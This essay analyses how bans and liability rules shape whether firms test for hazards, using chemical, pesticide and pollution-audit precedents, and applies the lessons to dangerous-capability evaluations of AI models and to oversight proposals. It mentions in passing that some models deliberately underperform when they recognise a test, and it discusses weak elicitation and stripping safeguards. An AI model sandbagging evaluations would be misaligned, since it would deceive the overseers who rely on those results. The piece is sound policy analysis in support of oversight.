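A law that makes a test illegal differs from one that bans a product after a bad result. Under the imagery laws, the person who runs the test may go to prison, while the developer may still be able to sell the model. This deters both the developer and outsiders such as Thorn, even when they badly want the answer. Under a zero-tolerance product rule, an outsider can test without that risk, but the developer could lose its model. A promise not to prosecute testers would solve most of the problem with the imagery laws, but it would do little for a developer mainly worried about losing its model.

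The difference is smaller than it may seem, because a tester creates no illegal image if the model refuses every request. The tester's legal risk is greatest when the test finds the problem, although even an unsuccessful attempt might be an offence.

The 2026 Act also creates an offence of making, possessing or supplying an image generator made or adapted to produce child abuse imagery. The maximum sentence is five years, and the offence was not yet in force in August 2026. It depends on what the model was made or adapted for, so a general-purpose model wouldn't become illegal merely because a test showed that it could produce such images. The UK government's factsheet *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026) says that the offence will not criminalise AI developers whose models offenders misuse.

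Someone accused of possessing or supplying an abuse-image generator can escape conviction by proving that they didn't know what it was and had no cause to suspect. The second condition makes it harder to benefit from choosing not to check. A website that stores models for its users also has little reason to avoid learning whether they are illegal, because it stays within the law if it promptly removes an illegal one after finding out.

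### If any demonstrated danger barred a model

Suppose a law banned models based on their abilities instead of their purpose. A developer could no longer release or use a model, whatever its safeguards, once anyone had shown that it had a dangerous capability, such as giving substantial help with making a biological weapon. No developer has worked under such a law, so any prediction of how developers would respond has to rely on their incentives and on what firms have done under other rules.

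Developers would probably run fewer dangerous-capability evaluations, at least if the law didn't require them, because a finding would mean losing the whole model instead of having to fix it. They would probably cut tests most when a model was close to having the capability, which is when the results would matter most. A developer with a weak model could still test it thoroughly, expect a clean result and advertise it. Karnofsky's account of Anthropic fits this projection only partly, since he described pressure over what to declare, not skipped tests.

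If the law required evaluations, developers would be more likely to respond with weaker elicitation, which is harder to detect than a missing test. Elicitation has no natural stopping point, because more of it might always reveal more. A developer could stop after a week and truthfully say that it had used ordinary methods.

Developers could also test only the finished version of a model, with its safeguards on. Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2024), in *Quantifying Detection Rates for Dangerous Capabilities*, list this as a barrier to good testing. A model that refuses dangerous requests can look harmless in such a test, but someone who bypassed the safeguards, or stole the model and removed them, could use its full capabilities.

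A regulator would find it hard to tell whether weak elicitation was deliberate, because tests are often too limited even without a ban. Bova and colleagues note that leading developers typically give outside evaluators little time before a release. When METR evaluated OpenAI's o1 model, it had much less to work with than its own example protocol recommended. Some models may also perform badly on purpose when they recognise a test, so a poor score might have nothing to do with the tester's effort.

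A developer could also narrow its threat models, which describe who might cause harm, what they already know and how an AI system could help them. For example, it could define the biological danger as guiding an untrained person through every step of making one particular germ. An excellent evaluation of that scenario could find nothing even if the model would be very useful to a trained scientist stuck on a single step. No evaluation can cover every route to harm, and a narrow one is often easier to interpret. But under the ban, each extra scenario would give the developer another chance to lose its model and no benefit from a positive result.

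A developer can also look safer over time by choosing which risks to test. Bova and colleagues point out that developers compete to appear safe, so they may favour tests of risks that fall as models become more capable. A more capable model may make fewer careless factual mistakes, for example, and its developer could publish steady improvements on those tests while the model was also getting better at breaking into networks.

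### Leaving the result open

A ban on "demonstrated" capabilities would give developers a reason to leave results inconclusive. Suppose a developer asks 40 people to attempt a harmless laboratory task that resembles part of making a weapon, and gives 20 of them access to its model. Six people succeed with the model and two succeed without it. The success rate is three times as high with the model, but chance alone would produce a gap this large about 12 percent of the time, so the developer could reasonably say that the trial hadn't demonstrated anything.

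Laboratory trials with people are expensive, so a developer may run a small one because of its budget. It would be more suspicious if the developer got a worrying result from a small trial and didn't run a larger one. Bova and colleagues describe a related problem in which people under a tight deadline dismiss early warnings as false alarms and put their remaining effort into justifying the dismissal. New tests designed to justify it can then make the overall evidence more reassuring than it should be.

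Some disputes would remain even after a large trial. In *The AI Eval Political Economy*, Anton Leicht compares evaluation results to the drawing that looks like either a rabbit or a duck. A typical result is that a model did something worrying under certain conditions. People who were already worried focus on what the model could do, while people who weren't focus on the testers having set up the conditions. He thinks this makes it harder to agree on thresholds for restricting models, since advocates of safety rules would say a model had crossed the threshold and critics would call the evidence a toy example.

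The wording of the law would matter a great deal. If the ban applied only to models shown to be dangerous, a model would stay on sale as long as its danger was in dispute. Anthropic and OpenAI, by contrast, have sometimes applied precautionary rules to themselves and adopted stricter safeguards when the question was unresolved.

### Testing later, and with fewer people watching

Developers often use a new model internally before they release it, for example to write code or help with research. If the ban applied only to releases, a developer could use a dangerous model internally indefinitely without testing it. If the ban also covered internal use, the developer might postpone the test to keep using the model. If internal use were worth a hypothetical $10 million a week, a developer that waited eight weeks to test would gain $80 million before it could lose the model. It would also have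 learned things that could help it build its next model.

During those weeks, a thief could steal the model, or the model could attack outside systems, as Anthropic's models did during badly configured tests. But late testing isn't always evasive. A model's abilities change during training, so a test in the first week might be a poor guide to the finished version. No one could say with much confidence that a developer had waited too long unless the rule specified when testing must happen.

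Developers would probably also give outsiders less access. If five independent teams each had a 20 percent chance of demonstrating the capability, there would be a 67 percent chance that at least one would succeed. To avoid this, a developer could refuse access before release and ban safety testing in its terms of use afterward, much as some slaughterhouses reportedly refused to sell beef to grinders that would test it. Leicht says that developers already influence which findings get attention through the access they give evaluators and the results they feature in system cards, which they publish to describe a model's tests. He thinks they currently use this influence partly to promote striking results. Under a ban, they would have reason to use it to avoid such results.

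Researchers inside a company might also publish less. A paper describing a better way to bring out a hidden ability would help a regulator or rival show that the company's own model had it. The company could reserve the method for internal decisions or discourage staff from developing it. Other developers would then repeat the same weak tests, and outsiders would find it harder to judge whether to trust a clean result. Less publication would be poor evidence that a company was avoiding detection, though, because it might withhold some methods to keep people from using them to misuse dangerous abilities.

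A literal ban on models with a dangerous ability could end some research, because it would also bar models built to test evaluations. Researchers sometimes train a model to have a dangerous ability or a hidden flaw to check whether their tests detect it, much as food laboratories add a known amount of bacteria to a sample. Without such a check, it is difficult to know how sensitive a test is. If an evaluation detects an ability in only six of ten models built to have it, a clean result on a new model is much less reassuring than if the evaluation had detected all ten.

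Legislators could avoid this by exempting models that researchers build for study and keep secure. The British law on abuse-image generators is a partial precedent, since authorised testers can have a defence to that offence. But a developer might describe a valuable internal model as a research model, so someone would have to enforce the exemption's limits.

The ban would probably encourage research on how to build models without dangerous abilities. Developers might leave material about dangerous germs out of the training data, or try to remove the knowledge after training. These methods may not remove the ability completely. Elissa Redmiles, a computer scientist at Georgetown University, told Mithani that in preliminary work her team filtered out about 94 percent of the training data for a particular concept, but the model could still produce images that combined it with something else.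 Under the ban, developers would want the removal to work, but they would have less reason to test thoroughly whether it had worked.

### How much danger thin testing could hide

Bova and colleagues built a mathematical model of what happens when tests are weak. They place an AI system's true danger on a single scale from 0 to 10 and estimate it by the most severe danger that any test detects. They assume that tests never give false alarms. Any error therefore makes the estimate too low. (They call this bias positive in one place, but by their own formula it is negative.)

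The quality of testing at each point on the scale is a detection rate. If the rate is a constant *k* and the true danger is *y*, the chance that the estimate will be no higher than some lower level *x* is

e^(−*k*(*y* − *x*))

If the detection rate is 0.5 and the true danger is 7, there is a 37 percent chance that the estimate will be 5 or less. On average, the estimate is too low by (1 − e^(−*ky*))/*k*, where *k* is the detection rate and *y* is the true danger. For a very dangerous system, this is close to 1/*k*, so halving the detection rate roughly doubles the average error.

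In their example, the threshold for an unacceptable system is 5. The table shows what happens when the true danger reaches 10. The detection rate is 2 for strong testing, 0.5 for weak testing, and 0.1 for very weak testing. The first two rates reproduce the results they report.

| Quality of testing | Average estimate when the true danger is 10 | Chance that testers still haven't detected a danger above 5 |
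|---|---|---|
| Strong throughout | 9.5 | Under 0.01% |
| Weak throughout | 8.0 | 8% |
| Strong up to 6, then very weak | 6.4 | 9% |
| Weak up to 6, then very weak | 5.4 | 41% |
| Strong up to 5, then very weak | 5.8 | 61% |

The last row applies their formula to a new case, to project what a developer might do if the law banned every system with a danger level above 5. Tests for dangers below 5 could only produce lawful results, so the developer might run them well and publish the results. It would have little reason to develop good tests for anything above 5. A system at 10 would then have a 61 percent chance of passing every test, and when it did, its estimated danger would average about 4.5.

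If the developer kept running strong tests just above the threshold, up to 6, the chance of missing the danger would fall from 61 percent to 9 percent. A regulator that looked only at the number of tests or their average quality could easily overlook this difference.

Weak testing also delays the discovery of danger. Suppose AI systems become one point more dangerous each period. With strong testing throughout, testers take half a period on average to discover that a system has crossed the threshold. With weak testing, they take about one and a half periods. These averages exclude crossings that testers never discover.

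Bova and colleagues attribute the shortage of tests to competition, not to a ban. Developers racing to release first have less time to test, and in one of their simulations spending on new tests falls as models improve. Estimates based on the tests are quite accurate at first, because early spending produced enough good tests, but a large error appears soon after the systems cross the danger threshold. By then, people might trust the tests because of their earlier accuracy. A ban could add to the shortage, but this is again a projection, and the shortage occurs in the simulation without one.

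Bova and colleagues chose the numbers to illustrate the model, so they aren't a forecast. They found it hard to estimate detection rates from real evaluations, and they warn that their assumptions are unlikely to hold in practice. An AI model may be very good at attacking networks and poor at biology, which a single scale can't represent. False alarms could push a real estimate upwards. Still, the calculation shows that a developer can hide a large danger without skipping many tests, if it tests weakly in the right place.

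### Why AI developers might respond differently

A sweetener maker can remain ignorant of whether its product causes tumours, but an AI developer would find it much harder to remain ignorant of its models' dangers, because it constantly measures their capabilities and advertises the results. Leicht argues that a dangerous ability is often a consequence of general improvement. For example, a model that is much better at finding faults in software will probably also be better at finding those an attacker could use. The developer would therefore have a good idea of the danger even if it never ran a dangerous-capability evaluation.

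Under the ban, a developer could still avoid a formal finding by never asking its model to attack a well-defended network, even if it knew the model was excellent at every ordinary software task. The developer would be less ignorant than the sweetener maker but would be acting just as lawfully, unless the rule required the more specific test for models with strong general performance. This is a projection, and it applies better to hacking than to biological weapons, because success in a laboratory may depend on practical skills that general tests don't measure.

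Users might also discover what a developer had avoided finding. Pfefferkorn says tens of millions of people use the major companies' models every day. If ten million people each had a one-in-ten-million chance of publicly demonstrating a dangerous ability, there would be a 63 percent chance that at least one of them would do it. A developer that expected this might prefer to test first, to avoid building a business around a model it was about to lose.

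Discovery by users only partly makes up for under-testing. A company could sell a model for six months before anyone demonstrated the danger, and by then it might be about to replace the model anyway. Users are also better at noticing some dangers than others. Someone can check fairly quickly whether a program breaks into a test computer, but most people can't safely check whether instructions for growing a dangerous germ would work.

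If a user finds a dangerous ability in an open-weight model after its release, a ban might come too late to help. Developers of these models publish the files needed to run them, so anyone can keep a copy and use it privately. A ban could stop the developer from distributing the model but couldn't retrieve those copies. In its work on child abuse imagery, AISI is particularly concerned about people misusing open-weight models after release.

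Alarming results can also help a developer. Leicht observes that reports of something new and frightening attract media attention, and that evidence of a model's skill in cybersecurity or biology suggests it is generally capable. He thinks evaluators' reports that OpenAI's models could plan and scheme helped the company's claim to be approaching human-level AI. If he is right, developers may want more of certain alarming results.

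Leicht argues from incentives and doesn't measure how often developers promote such results. He was writing around the time of OpenAI's o1 model, when, by his account, no government required a model to pass particular evaluations before release. A frightening result could therefore attract attention without losing the developer any sales. Under the hypothetical ban, the same result would take the model off the market. The developer might still use it to persuade investors that its next model would be valuable, but that would be a much smaller benefit. Developers would probably prefer a result just below the threshold, which would make the model look impressive while keeping it legal.

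Leicht also warns against evaluations that have no consequences. If developers keep releasing models after alarming results and nothing terrible happens, people may stop taking the results seriously. This is a reason to attach some response to a finding, though he would accept recommendations ranging from unrestricted release to no release.

Avoiding tests might eventually stop protecting the most capable models, if nearly everyone expected a competent evaluation to find a dangerous ability. The dispute would then probably move to definitions. Lawyers might argue over whether help with one step of an attack counts as a dangerous capability, whether a person could have found the same help in a textbook, and whether a demonstration by specialists is evidence of what ordinary users could do.

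Some of those arguments would be sound. A model that repeats what is in standard biology textbooks adds little danger, and an absolute rule that ignored this could ban useful models for no benefit. But the developer would have a lot of money at stake in each definition, as the makers of Orange No. 17 did when the FDA reconsidered what it meant to "induce" cancer. If businesses and the public already depended on the model, legislators might also suspend the ban, as Congress did for saccharin.

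## Which rules make firms look?

A firm avoids a test when a finding would hurt it more than not knowing, as the sweetener maker did under the ban. Lawmakers can make ignorance worse for the firm, make a finding less damaging, or have someone else do the testing. Governments have tried most of these remedies on chemicals, factories, aircraft and farm animals. Several worked on one part of the problem but left another part to the firm.

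### Data before sale

When a law bars sales without test results, a firm that avoids testing loses the whole product. American pesticide law works this way. Wagner lists pesticide makers among the few manufacturers in the country who must run prescribed toxicity tests to get their products onto the market or keep them there. The duty to keep testing matters because food law was weakest for ingredients already on sale. EPA can order new studies of a registered pesticide and suspend its registration if nobody supplies them.

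In the 1984 academy study, pesticides were about half as likely as industrial chemicals to have no toxicity information. The law probably explains much of that difference, though people also have more reason to study a product designed to kill living things.

A required test can still be worthless if it is done badly or dishonestly. In the 1970s, federal investigators discovered that Industrial Bio-Test Laboratories, a large contract laboratory in Illinois, had faked or botched many of the animal studies that chemical companies used to win approvals. A jury convicted three former company officials in 1983. Regulators responded to the discovery with rules on how laboratories must run studies and keep records that inspectors can check.

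The European Union extended the duty to ordinary industrial chemicals in 2007 with a regulation called REACH. Anyone who makes or imports at least one tonne of a chemical a year must register it with the European Chemicals Agency (ECHA) and supply safety data. Larger volumes require more data. REACH also covered chemicals already in use, so it avoided the Catch-22 in the American law.

Two German audits checked whether the registration files contained what the law required. In their *REACH Compliance* reports, Oertel, Maul and colleagues (2017) covered the chemicals with the highest volumes, and Oertel, Menz and colleagues (2020) covered the next band down. Both audits judged each endpoint separately. An endpoint is a question that a file must cover, such as whether the chemical causes mutations or harms an unborn child. The ranges in the table show how much the results varied between endpoints.

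| Volume per year | Files examined | Adequate | Inadequate | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 tonnes or more | 1,814 | 19–56% | 12–61% | 12–61% |
| 100 to 1,000 tonnes | 2,053 screened, 500 checked in full | 14–57% (average 45%) | 9–46% (average 24%) | 11–76% (average 31%) |

REACH therefore produced a great deal of data, but at least about a quarter of the entries in the lower band fell short. The auditors left many others undecided, often because checking them would have taken too long. An entry could be rated "adequate" without a completed test if it included a good reason for skipping the test or, in the second audit, a proposal to run it later.

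The results of ECHA's own checks look worse. According to the Food Packaging Forum, a non-profit, ECHA examined 222 files in 2017 and asked for more information in 151 cases. But it had mostly picked chemicals of potential concern, so the 68 percent failure rate doesn't describe the average file. Britain now runs its own version of REACH. HSE's *Information on evaluation activity in 2025 (Article 54 reporting)* records 13 completed checks that year, six of which led to draft decisions. We can't learn much about the quality of British files from so few checks, and a firm would have little reason to expect one.

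Many of the gaps come from waivers and substitutes for tests. For example, a firm may argue that a similar chemical has already been tested and that the result carries over, which regulators call read-across. This argument can be sound, and REACH encourages it because the EU wants to limit animal testing. But the firm chooses which similar chemical to cite, and if it expects a bad result from its own chemical, it has a reason to pick one that tested well.

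Firms have a reason to submit incomplete data when checks are rare and penalties are weak. In an invented example, a firm omits a $500,000 study, has a 5 percent chance of being checked, and would only be ordered to run the study if caught. Omitting it saves the firm $475,000 on average. A data requirement loses much of its force if a firm can start selling with an incomplete file.

### Making ignorance expensive

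Wagner proposed in 1997 to use the courts instead. A victim ordinarily has to prove that a chemical caused her illness, but under Wagner's reform a court would presume that it did if the manufacturer hadn't done minimal safety testing. The victim would have to show only that the testing was inadequate, that she was exposed to the product in normal or foreseeable use, and that it might have caused her serious harm. The manufacturer could rebut the presumption by proving the product harmless, for example with new tests or evidence from related chemicals.

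The minimum would be low. Wagner wanted a scientific panel to set it, but suggested one or two short laboratory studies for the time being, starting with the Ames test. Firms could share the cost and would have five to ten years to prepare. A firm that ran a comprehensive set of tests and found its product safe would be immune from these lawsuits.

Suppose a court would now make the sweetener maker pay $150 million for a hazardous product it hadn't tested, while a firm that tested and missed the hazard would still expect to pay $60 million. The payoff from not testing falls from $88 million to $70 million, which is less than the $78.8 million from testing even under a ban, so the firm tests. Any damages above about $106 million for an untested hazard would have the same effect.

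The firm would still prefer a poor test if it met the minimum. Immunity after a sensitive test doesn't change this under a ban. Even if the firm owed nothing for a hazard the sensitive test missed, its payoff would rise only to $80 million, compared with $83.6 million for the poor test.

Wagner saw a similar weakness in the middle of her own scheme. A firm that did the minimum testing and got a worrying result would return to the old rules, under which the victim has to prove causation with extensive evidence, so the firm would have little legal reason to run the bigger study that might supply that evidence. She expected any follow-up to come mainly from market pressure.

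The presumption could also be unfair, because people who had used an untested product might sue its maker over cancers it didn't cause. Wagner accepted that this might be punitive and suggested that damages might need a cap. She thought the harshness was justified because minimal tests are cheap, and would be temporary because firms would soon learn to run them. That seems plausible for a $2,000 test, but the proposal hasn't been tried as a general rule, so her prediction can't yet be checked.

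### Forgiving what a firm finds

The opposite approach is to reduce the penalty for violations that companies find themselves. Under its audit policy, issued in 1995 and revised in 2000, EPA drops the punitive part of a fine if a company discovers a violation through systematic self-checking, reports it within 21 days and corrects it promptly. If the company discovered the violation some other way, EPA can cut that part by 75 percent. In either case, EPA can still collect whatever money the company saved by breaking the law. The policy excludes repeat violations and those that caused serious harm.

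In an invented example, a factory is deciding whether to pay $10,000 for an audit. There is a 20 percent chance that it has a violation, which would cost $20,000 to correct and carry a $1 million fine. EPA would catch 10 percent of violations without an audit and half of them after one, because the audit creates records that an inspector can read.

Without the audit, the factory expects to pay $20,000 in fines. With it, the factory expects to pay $114,000, because its own records create extra risk. If EPA waives the fine for reported violations, the audit and repairs cost only $14,000 on average, so the factory looks. But leniency works only when there is a real chance that someone else will find the problem. If EPA would catch only 5 percent of violations on its own, the factory would expect to pay $10,000 without the audit, and it wouldn't look even with the waiver.

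Pfaff and Sanchirico (2000), in *Environmental Self-Auditing*, analyse why an ordinary fine is a poor way to encourage firms both to look for violations and to correct them. If the fine is the same whether or not a firm looked, the firm that looked may be worse off. They show that a regulator could solve this by making the fine depend on how hard the firm had investigated. Regulators usually can't observe that directly, so Pfaff and Sanchirico consider three substitutes: how the regulator learned of the violation, whether the firm disclosed it, and what the firm did to correct it. For example, if an inspector learned of the violation from the firm's own audit, the firm had evidently been looking.

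EPA's policy has been less impressive in practice than in theory. In *Big Field, Small Potatoes* (2004), Pfaff and Sanchirico compared the violations that companies reported with those that EPA found in its ordinary enforcement. The reported violations were typically more minor, and more often concerned paperwork than emissions. Companies may have withheld the serious ones, or their audits may have been better at finding missing forms. Either way, a count of disclosures would overstate the policy's success. The same caution applies to EPA's 1991 amnesty, which brought out old studies but gave companies no incentive to produce new ones.

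In *The Potentially Perverse Effects of Corporate Criminal Liability* (1994), Jennifer Arlen identifies a related problem in criminal law. She considers a company that is liable for its employees' crimes whether or not it tried to prevent them. Monitoring discourages crime, but it also produces evidence for prosecutors. Suppose that without monitoring, employees commit ten crimes a year and prosecutors detect one. With monitoring, employees commit six and prosecutors detect three. If the fine is $1 million per detected crime, monitoring raises the company's yearly fines from $1 million to $3 million. The company is therefore better off not monitoring, even though monitoring would prevent four crimes a year.

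If the fine fell to $200,000 for a company that monitored properly, monitoring would reduce its expected fines to $600,000. Arlen and Reinier Kraakman later developed the case for adjusting penalties this way. The reduction has to be reliable, because a company that isn't sure of getting it still has to worry about the full fine.

Since 1976, American pilots, air traffic controllers and others have been able to send confidential reports of mistakes to NASA, which has no power to punish them. If a pilot reports an accidental violation within ten days, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) generally won't impose a penalty, unless the violation involved a crime or accident. The scheme collects what people already know, and because reporting is voluntary, it can't show how common a mistake is.

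A separate FAA programme encourages airlines to routinely collect and analyse flight-recorder data to find unsafe patterns, such as landings that are too fast. Under a 2001 rule, the FAA promises not to use data from approved programmes to punish the airline or its crews, except for criminal or deliberate acts. An airline can therefore look for problems in ordinary flights without creating a case against itself, which is close to the protection the sweetener maker lacked. But airlines also have their own reasons to avoid crashes, so the promise may work less well for a firm whose product mostly harms strangers.

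The 2003 *Listeria* rule for meat plants also offers a form of leniency, although it doesn't use that term. When a plant finds a harmless relative of the dangerous species, the first step is cleaning.

### Does leniency excuse harm?

The main objection to leniency is that it excuses a firm for harm it has done. Someone harmed by a leak has no reason to care that the firm itself found it. A firm that expects forgiveness may also do less to prevent leaks.

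Leniency can be narrow. A regulator can waive the punishment but still require the firm to fix the problem and compensate anyone it hurt. It can also refuse leniency for deliberate violations, repeat violations and serious harm, as the EPA and FAA do in different ways. Without leniency, often nobody discovers the violation, so the firm isn't punished and the harm continues.

The ban's effect on prevention is harder to dismiss. When the sweetener maker had to run the sensitive test, it bought the $8 million redesign only under the ban. Damages for hazards the firm missed would make the redesign worthwhile under the graded rule only if a court charged more than $620 million, about twice the harm.

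But the ban creates the stronger incentive only if the firm can't avoid the test. A firm that can stay ignorant under the ban expects to pay $60 million for a hazardous product, so the redesign is worth only $6 million to the firm, which doesn't buy it either. The objection is therefore considerably stronger where a regulator can force a good test, because leniency gives up much less deterrence where testing is optional.

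### Testers the firm doesn't choose

The best evidence for any of these remedies comes from a randomised trial in the Indian state of Gujarat. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes the trial, which the researchers ran with the state's pollution regulator over two years. The law already required highly polluting plants to have an outside auditor measure their pollution three times a year. Each plant chose and paid its own auditor.

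Everyone involved thought the audits were unreliable. Plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees for an audit, and auditors and plants said a report could cost as little as 10,000. Taking and analysing the samples properly at a textile plant, the most common kind in the study, would have cost about 40,000, so some auditors were evidently writing down readings they hadn't taken.

The trial covered 473 plants. About half stayed under the old system and the rest got a new one with four parts:

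- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- A central fund paid the auditor a fixed 45,000 rupees.
- Independent engineers repeated a random 20 percent of the readings, without warning and usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, auditors' pay depended on how closely their readings matched the repeat measurements. The most accurate half got 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter got 35,000.

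Under the old system, 29 percent of audits falsely reported pollution below the legal limit, and many of the false readings were just below it. Under the new system, auditors were 80 percent less likely to report a false pass. Audit firms that worked under both systems at once were more truthful under the new one, so the improvement didn't come only from hiring more honest auditors. Plants also cut their pollution by an average of 0.21 standard deviations, with most of the reduction at the dirtiest plants.

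That last result matters because an accurate test does little good if nobody acts on it. The regulator could order a plant to close, but in practice it kept its harshest penalties for plants far above the limit. The plants therefore faced something like a graded rule, so the trial doesn't show how they would have reacted if any reading over the limit had led to closure.

The trial also can't separate the effects of the package's individual parts. Duflo and colleagues found some non-experimental evidence that the accuracy bonus helped, but argue that the parts support each other. Without repeat measurements, for example, a plant could bribe the auditor it was assigned.

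The new system made audits more honest, but about 30 percent of the plants under it still submitted no audit each year, which was not significantly different from the share under the old system. Some of those plants had closed, or their managers said the law didn't cover them. Managers also knew the date of each audit in advance, so they could run their plants cleaner that day, as some American deli-meat plants did.

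### Paying for bad news

Governments sometimes compensate people for the losses they suffer when a hazard is found. When a dangerous animal disease breaks out, officials may have to kill a whole herd or flock. A farmer who expected no compensation would have good reason not to report a few sick animals, so many countries pay farmers for the animals that officials kill.

Generous compensation gives farmers less reason to keep disease out. Gramig, Horan and Wolf (2009), in *Livestock Disease Indemnity Design When Moral Hazard Is Followed by Adverse Selection*, point out that the government can't easily see either a farmer's precautions or whether the animals are infected, and that the payment affects both. Britain's bird flu rules partly address this by paying farmers for healthy birds that officials kill but not for sick or dead ones. Each day of delay can therefore reduce a farmer's compensation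 as more birds fall sick or die. In late 2024, the United States began requiring some poultry farms to pass an audit of their precautions before they could receive further compensation.

The sweetener maker would test under the ban if the government paid it at least $51 million after a finding. With that payment, the $8 million redesign would be worth only about $5 million to the firm, so it would look for hazards but do less to prevent them. The public would also be paying a firm that might have been hurting people for years. Compensation is easier to defend for farmers, who often can't stop a wild bird from infecting a flock. For an AI developer, even agreeing on a sum would be hard, because the value of a leading model depends on what competitors release next.

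### What the new AI rules cover

Most of the recent AI rules deal better with disclosure than with test quality. The table compares the main laws and proposals.

| Measure | Decision to test | Sensitivity of the test | Disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and its code of practice | Required for the most capable general-purpose models | Calls for state-of-the-art methods | Reports to the EU's AI Office |
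| California and New York laws | Depends on the developer's own framework | Mostly up to the developer | Published summaries and incident reports |
| Illinois audits, from 2028 | Covered if auditors can object to missing tests | Covered if auditors can examine methods | Outside check on the developer's claims |
| Embedded evaluators | Could notice skipped tests | Could notice weak elicitation | Depends on what they may publish |
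| Safe harbour for researchers | Lets outsiders test | Limited by their access | Outsiders may publish |
| Results before and after safeguards | Requires both kinds of test | Shows whether safeguards hide an ability | Main purpose |

The EU AI Act comes closest to the pesticide model. It requires developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" to evaluate them, including by attacking them as a hostile user would. Developers can show that they comply by following a voluntary code of practice, which calls for enough elicitation to match what a realistic attacker could achieve and for tests on versions of the model with few safeguards. The code addresses sensitivity directly, as FDA's rules on detection methods for animal drugs do, but elicitation has no unit comparable to FDA's parts per billion. A "state of the art" standard may also be low if every developer tests weakly.

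The code also generally calls for independent outside evaluators, unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or the developer can't find anyone qualified. The developer normally picks the evaluators. A further worry, drawn from REACH, is that a regulator may receive a long file and lack the time to judge its arguments for skipping a test.

California's law, SB 53, has applied since January 2026. Large developers must publish a framework for assessing catastrophic risks, follow it, and summarise the results when they release a new model. They must also send the state regular summaries of the risks from using models internally. New York's RAISE Act, as amended, is broadly similar and takes effect in January 2027. These laws make it harder to hide a result or abandon a promised test. But a developer that promises fewer tests in its framework has fewer to carry out, and the laws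 don't set a minimum sensitivity for tests.

The published information may still be useful. Williams and Freund note that Anthropic's Risk Reports are broadly consistent with what California and the EU code require, so some of this initially voluntary practice now has a legal counterpart. Anthropic's policy requires outside review of a report only in narrow circumstances. Version 3.0 required it if the report covered a "highly capable" model and had been heavily redacted. The reviewer would then judge whether the redactions changed the conclusions. Such a review checks disclosure and wouldn't reveal much about a test that nobody ran.

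Illinois will require outside audits from 2028. Their value will depend heavily on what auditors may question. If auditors check only whether a developer followed its framework, a developer with weak tests could pass every year. To give the developer a reason to test well, auditors would need to examine the elicitation and ideally repeat some of it. Gujarat had required audits by law for more than a decade before the trial, with certified auditors and limits on how long an audit firm could serve one plant, but the readings were still often false.

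### Evaluators inside the company

In September 2026, Anthropic's Dario Amodei proposed in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that developers embed outside evaluators in their companies. Anthropic committed to doing so, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged to match it. An embedded evaluator could see what a visitor would miss, such as a worrying pilot study with no follow-up or an elicitation method that the company uses for its products but leaves out of its safety tests.

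Working closely with the company is also a risk. Duflo and colleagues cite earlier research that suggests auditors find it psychologically impossible to stay impartial when deeply involved in a client's interests. Their own trial is more encouraging, since auditors reported more truthfully once their pay and future work no longer depended on pleasing the plant. An embedded evaluator whom the developer can dismiss would be in much the same position as auditors under Gujarat's old system.

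Copying the trial would mean paying evaluators from a common fund, assigning them to developers at random, and having a second team repeat a random share of the tests. Random assignment would be difficult because so few organisations can do the work, whereas Gujarat had 42 audit firms in the trial's first year. Anthropic has said that there are no well-established organisations for broad outside review of its reports. Williams and Freund reply that Anthropic could help create such organisations by promising to use them.

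### Freeing outsiders to test

Outside researchers face different obstacles, since a company may suspend their accounts or threaten legal action if they probe a model for dangerous behaviour. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre and colleagues, 2024) proposes that developers promise not to do either to researchers who act in good faith and follow agreed rules on disclosure. The British scheme for authorised testers of abuse imagery would similarly remove a criminal risk, but only for testers whom a minister approves.

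A safe harbour wouldn't reduce the developer's losses from a bad result, but it could still change the developer's decision about testing, because ignorance is less attractive when others are likely to find the problem. If outside teams had a 67 percent chance of discovering a hazard in the sweetener, and discovery meant losing the product, the firm would gain about $2.9 million by testing under the ban. But the firm might prefer to keep the teams out, so a safe harbour that depends on the developer's goodwill is weakest when a finding would cost the developer most.

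Access limits what outsiders can find. A promise not to sue them doesn't let them test an unreleased model or a version without safeguards, and the released version may refuse dangerous requests.

Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues (2025) argue in *Mind the Mitigation Gap* that developers should report test results from both before and after they add safeguards. The earlier tests show what someone could get from the model by stealing it or successfully jailbreaking it, and the later ones show whether the safeguards work. A developer that reports only the later results can present a dangerous model as safe, while reporting only the earlier ones leaves people unsure how safe the released product is.

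They illustrated this with four models that are now old. They first asked each model chemistry questions related to weapons but harmless enough not to trigger a refusal, as a substitute for testing it without safeguards, and then turned the questions into openly dangerous requests. OpenAI's o1 and GPT-4o both answered 70 to 75 percent of the knowledge questions correctly, but GPT-4o complied with about half of the dangerous requests and o1 with fewer than 15 percent. GPT-4o was more worrying because it had the knowledge and often complied, a combination that either test alone would have missed. The thresholds they used to sort the models were arbitrary, as they acknowledge, and a multiple-choice score is a poor measure of whether someone could make a weapon.

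Bowen and colleagues needed the substitute because they had no access to the models without safeguards. They want government institutes to have that access, under strict security, so that outsiders can check the company's results. Readers would still learn little from two sets of numbers if the test was weak. Bowen and colleagues criticise Meta for saying only that it had "not detected" a meaningful increase in what malicious people could do with its Llama 3.1 model. Readers can't judge such a statement without knowing how hard Meta looked.
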